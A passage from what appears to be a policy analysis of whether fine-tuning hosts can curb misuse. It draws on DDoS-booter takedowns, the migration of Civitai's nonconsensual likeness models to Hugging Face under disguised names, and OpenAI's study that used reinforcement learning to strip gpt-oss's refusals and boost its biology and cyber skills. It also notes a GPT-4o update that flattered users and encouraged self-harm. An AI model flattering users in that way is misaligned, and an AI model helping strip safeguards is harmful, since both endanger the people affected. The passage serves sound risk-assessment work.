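The first wave took about half of the active booters offline. Those that returned, mostly under very similar addresses, attracted 80–90% fewer visits than before. Smaller new booters took over the lost business rather than the largest survivors, and the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. In the formula, *r* was well below one at first and then rose towards it.

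Even the temporary drop may not be entirely due to the police. Attacks often fall around Christmas, and in two of the four datasets they also fell significantly the year before, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound on the combined effect of the takedown and the season.

Many customers seem to have had no alternative ready, since about 75% of the internet addresses that reached the warning page had visited only one seized booter. Only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy or a similar service that hides the visitor's address, which suggests that most customers were not very careful or skilled. Such people are probably the easiest to stop, at least for a while.

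The operators adapted faster than the police could discourage them. Nine of the 11 booters seized in May had already lost an address in December. After the May seizure, half of the nine were running again within about an hour of registering a new address. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that one of the 15 booters seized in a 2018 FBI operation had similarly prepared by registering a spare address six months earlier. Three days after the seizure, that address was among the million most visited websites.

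Some booters have lasted for years. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that US authorities seized NightmareStresser in September 2026. The service had already lost an address in 2022, and court documents linked it to hundreds of attacks since then.

The comparison with hosted tuning is imperfect, and the differences push *r* in both directions. Police tried to close whole services, whereas a tuning host rejects individual customers, who can go to a competitor without waiting for a new service to appear, so *r* should be higher. Tuning a small model also takes only a gaming PC, while a large attack takes a network of other people's machines or servers.

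Booter customers also need the service each time they attack someone, so a six-week disruption can prevent the attacks they would have launched in that time, even if they return afterwards. Someone who wants a harmful tuned model has to succeed only once and can then keep the file. A similar disruption to hosted tuning might therefore delay a good deal of misuse but prevent much less.

Booter operators, however, wanted their customers back, so they announced new addresses on Telegram and extended subscriptions to make up for lost time. A legitimate tuning host has no reason to help a rejected customer find another route, and *r* could therefore be lower for beginners who need that help.

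### Warnings and records

Police have also tried to deter booter customers with warnings. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people searching for DDoS services that the attacks were illegal. According to earlier research that Vu and colleagues cite, the campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect faded soon after the advertisements ended.

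More recent operations have used the booters' own records. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) reports that police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters in April 2026, after seized databases had given Europol information on more than three million accounts.

A tuning host has similar customer records and could send a warning to someone whose tuning job looked suspicious. A warning would probably work best on people who think of misuse as a prank or don't realise that anyone can see it. It would do little against someone who had used a false name, and it couldn't reach self-hosters, who have no account with a host. Nobody appears to have tested such warnings on tuning customers.

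Researchers would also find it harder to measure the result. Vu and colleagues could count attacks because decoy servers and network companies record the traffic. A privately tuned model leaves no comparable record, so a fall in blocked jobs could mean people had given up or were working on their own machines.

### Models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face

Civitai's May 2025 ban on content depicting real people is a closer parallel to hosted tuning, but it is less well measured. The ban covered AI models that recreate someone's likeness, which many users had used to make sexual images of women without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that University of Zurich researchers found Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models.

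Over 5,000 of the models that Civitai removed soon reappeared on Hugging Face. Civitai had given uploaders a short period before the removal, and volunteers used it to organise an archive. They shared software that copied models in batches and gave the copies names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would miss them. But the volunteers also built a separate website that matched each deleted model to its new location.

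The ban still caused trouble for people who wanted such models. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* described Civitai as a critical resource for making this material. 404 Media's search of Hugging Face found only about one in ten of the deleted models, though others may have survived elsewhere. But Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the material wasn't difficult to find because anyone could use the archive's search tool. Hugging Face later removed some of the models. A follow-up, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found that many others remained and that most of the uploaders identified earlier still seemed to have accounts.

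Another weakness of the formula is that it treats each person's success as separate. In this case, a small group of skilled volunteers restored access for everyone who could find their website. Similarly, one person who removes the refusals from an open-weight text model can publish the result and raise *r* for everyone whom hosts turn away.

The comparison holds best for general-purpose models that don't refuse requests, which people already share openly. It holds less well for a model tuned on private data for one crime, since its maker would rarely want to publish it. Civitai also deleted finished models that anyone could have copied beforehand, whereas a host that rejects a training file stops the job before there is a model to copy.

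### What deliberately harmful tuning achieved

How much a safeguard matters also depends on how dangerous the tuned model would be. If tuning an open-weight model adds little to what people can already do, blocking the job prevents little harm, even when the customer gives up on tuning it.

Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* defines marginal risk as the harmful capabilities a model enables "beyond what is already possible". By the same reasoning, a hosting service adds no risk if the customer would get an equally harmful model without it.

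OpenAI ran a detailed study of marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data, good reinforcement learning software and at least $1 million for computing, but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

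The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its ordinary abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, including questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges and reserved the professional-level ones for the final test.

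The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which for biology means a model could give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats.

Tuning made a large difference on some biology tests. The released model scored zero on written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The tuned version scored higher than human experts, who scored only about 20%, but it did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three.

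Fine-tuning barely improved cybersecurity performance. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for searching public code but would be conspicuous on a live system.

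The paper attributes the difference between the biology and cybersecurity results to what tuning changed. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tests, and browsing rarely helped with them. The model failed those tests mainly because it managed time badly, misused tools or gave up too early, and a little extra training didn't fix these problems.

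If much of the danger comes from removing refusals, the most important job for hosts to block is also the cheapest to run elsewhere. Training a model in a dangerous specialism takes more data and better software, so it may be easier to stop. Services such as Tinker provide the reinforcement-learning infrastructure that Wallace and colleagues assumed their attacker already had, so refusing service could set back someone who had the data but lacked the engineering skill.

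### Who checked the results

OpenAI designed the study, ran most of the tests and had an interest in releasing the model. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, worked with it on four more tests. On average, the tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, when both could browse the web. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the tuned model had not reached the High level. OpenAI didn't release the tuned versions, so outsiders can't repeat its tests on the same models.

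The comparison with other open-weight models was also uneven, because Wallace and colleagues tuned only gpt-oss. Tuning the other models might have improved their scores too, so the study probably overstates how far gpt-oss went beyond what was already available. But the study could also understate what gpt-oss can do, because the training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and the researchers didn't try to put back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's pretraining data.

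In 2026, Thinking Machines tested versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small without refusals and found that they gave no new help. The test had a narrower aim than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to become better at dangerous subjects, and Thinking Machines doesn't mention doing the same with its models.

| | OpenAI's gpt-oss study | Thinking Machines' Inkling study |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the tuning | Remove refusals and improve dangerous skills | Remove refusals |
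| Subjects tested | Biology and cybersecurity | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity |
| Compared with | o3 and several open-weight models | Existing open-weight models, not named |
| Main result | Below o3 overall; small gain over open models in biology | No new help |
| Detail published | Methods in outline, with scores | Short summary, no scores |
| Outside checks | SecureBio, on biology | Four organisations tested Inkling; unclear whether they tested the compliant versions |

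Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, the work closest to the tuning study. Scale AI tested general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. Depending on the subject, they found either no ability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond existing open models or no meaningfully weaker safeguards. These findings support the company's view of the released model, but they aren't an independent check of the version without refusals.

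Both studies compare a model with what was available at the time, so their conclusions can soon become outdated. They can also miss a gradual rise in risk. Suppose each new open model scored four points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology. Each developer could truthfully describe its release as a small step, but five releases would raise the score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

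Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes an example from October 2026 in which an open-weight model called GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A finding that the next release adds nothing new is less reassuring when people can already download a model with that ability.

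Neither study shows how risk changes with an attacker's resources. OpenAI tested a well-funded and skilled attacker, but most would-be misusers have much less money and skill. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the link between resources and risk is poorly understood and is offering researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits to study such questions. An answer would also help fill in the formula by showing which rejected customers could reach a dangerous result on their own.

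### How far open models trail closed ones

A closed-model vendor's safeguards matter more if its models are much more capable than any model people can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

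The gap may be wider in some areas, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch's October estimate was six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's overall estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. The analysis also notes that some hosts may serve degraded versions of open models, which would lower their scores and make the gap look wider than it is.

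However, these estimates concern the best closed models, and vendors often let customers fine-tune only older ones. In Epoch's scores from May, some open models match or beat those older models.

| Model | Who can tune it | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Remaining customers of OpenAI's self-serve service | 137.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anyone with the hardware | 140.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google Cloud customers, as of November 2025 | 146.7 |
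| GPT-5 | Approved Microsoft customers | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Anyone with the hardware | 151.6 |

The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. The first premise of the sceptical argument is false for GPT-4.1, but a customer whom OpenAI prevents from tuning it could probably get a model at least as capable by tuning gpt-oss-120b on a single rented H100. OpenAI's check therefore prevents misuse mainly by people who can't tune an open model themselves. The check would matter much more if OpenAI opened its newest models to tuning, because a rejected customer might have to wait months for an open model of similar ability.

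Kimi K2.6 also scores higher than o3 (147.3), the comparison model in OpenAI's gpt-oss study. Again, the margins of error overlap, and a general score doesn't measure biological risk. But a developer testing a fine-tuned open model today could no longer assume that it would stay below o3.

### Hosted tuning as a stage before release

Stanford HAI and Thinking Machines draw different lessons from the risks of fine-tuning services. Stanford HAI emphasises that closed models have much in common with open ones when customers can fine-tune them. It concludes that no existing safeguard is guaranteed to stop customers from removing the refusals of either kind of model. It advises policymakers to worry less about whether a model is open or closed and more about how people use it.

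Thinking Machines agrees that hosted tuning allows worse misuse than inference access, where customers can only send prompts to a model. But it argues that the risk is lower than with open weights, because the host can monitor customers and cut them off.

Customers can remove refusals through a tuning service, as Stanford HAI says, but the company can respond afterwards, as Thinking Machines says, if it still controls the weights. It has that control only if it has not released the base model and the customer has no usable copy of the tuned one.

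Suppose Thinking Machines offers a new model on Tinker three months before publishing its weights. A customer removes the model's refusals in the first week, and the company notices and closes the account. If the customer never downloaded anything, they lose the tuned model and can't yet get the base model elsewhere. If they have already downloaded the complete tuned weights, closing the account does very little to stop them from using the model.

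Neither condition holds for most of what Tinker offers now. Anyone can download Qwen and Inkling, and customers can export their tuned weights. Because these models are already open, hosted tuning isn't a stage before their weights are released.

Open-weight releases are hard to reverse, which Casper and colleagues illustrate by contrasting two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testing found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, since people were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

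Staged access is most useful to a developer whose model is ahead of every open one. While the weights are private, a rejected customer has no equal substitute, so *r* is low. Most of that advantage disappears once another company publishes the weights of a comparable model, even if the first developer keeps its weights private. Thinking Machines said that open models at least as strong as Inkling in the dangerous subjects were already available when it was released, so a few months of hosted-only access would have given little protection.

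For a stronger model, the delay could give other people time to prepare. Thinking Machines proposes giving defenders early access so they can find weaknesses and repair systems. Vetted defenders could also tune the model to detect attacks. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

Each group given access adds more people who might misuse the model, so the company would have to decide how widely to open each stage. It hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop. Casper and colleagues list staged deployment among the field's unsolved technical problems.
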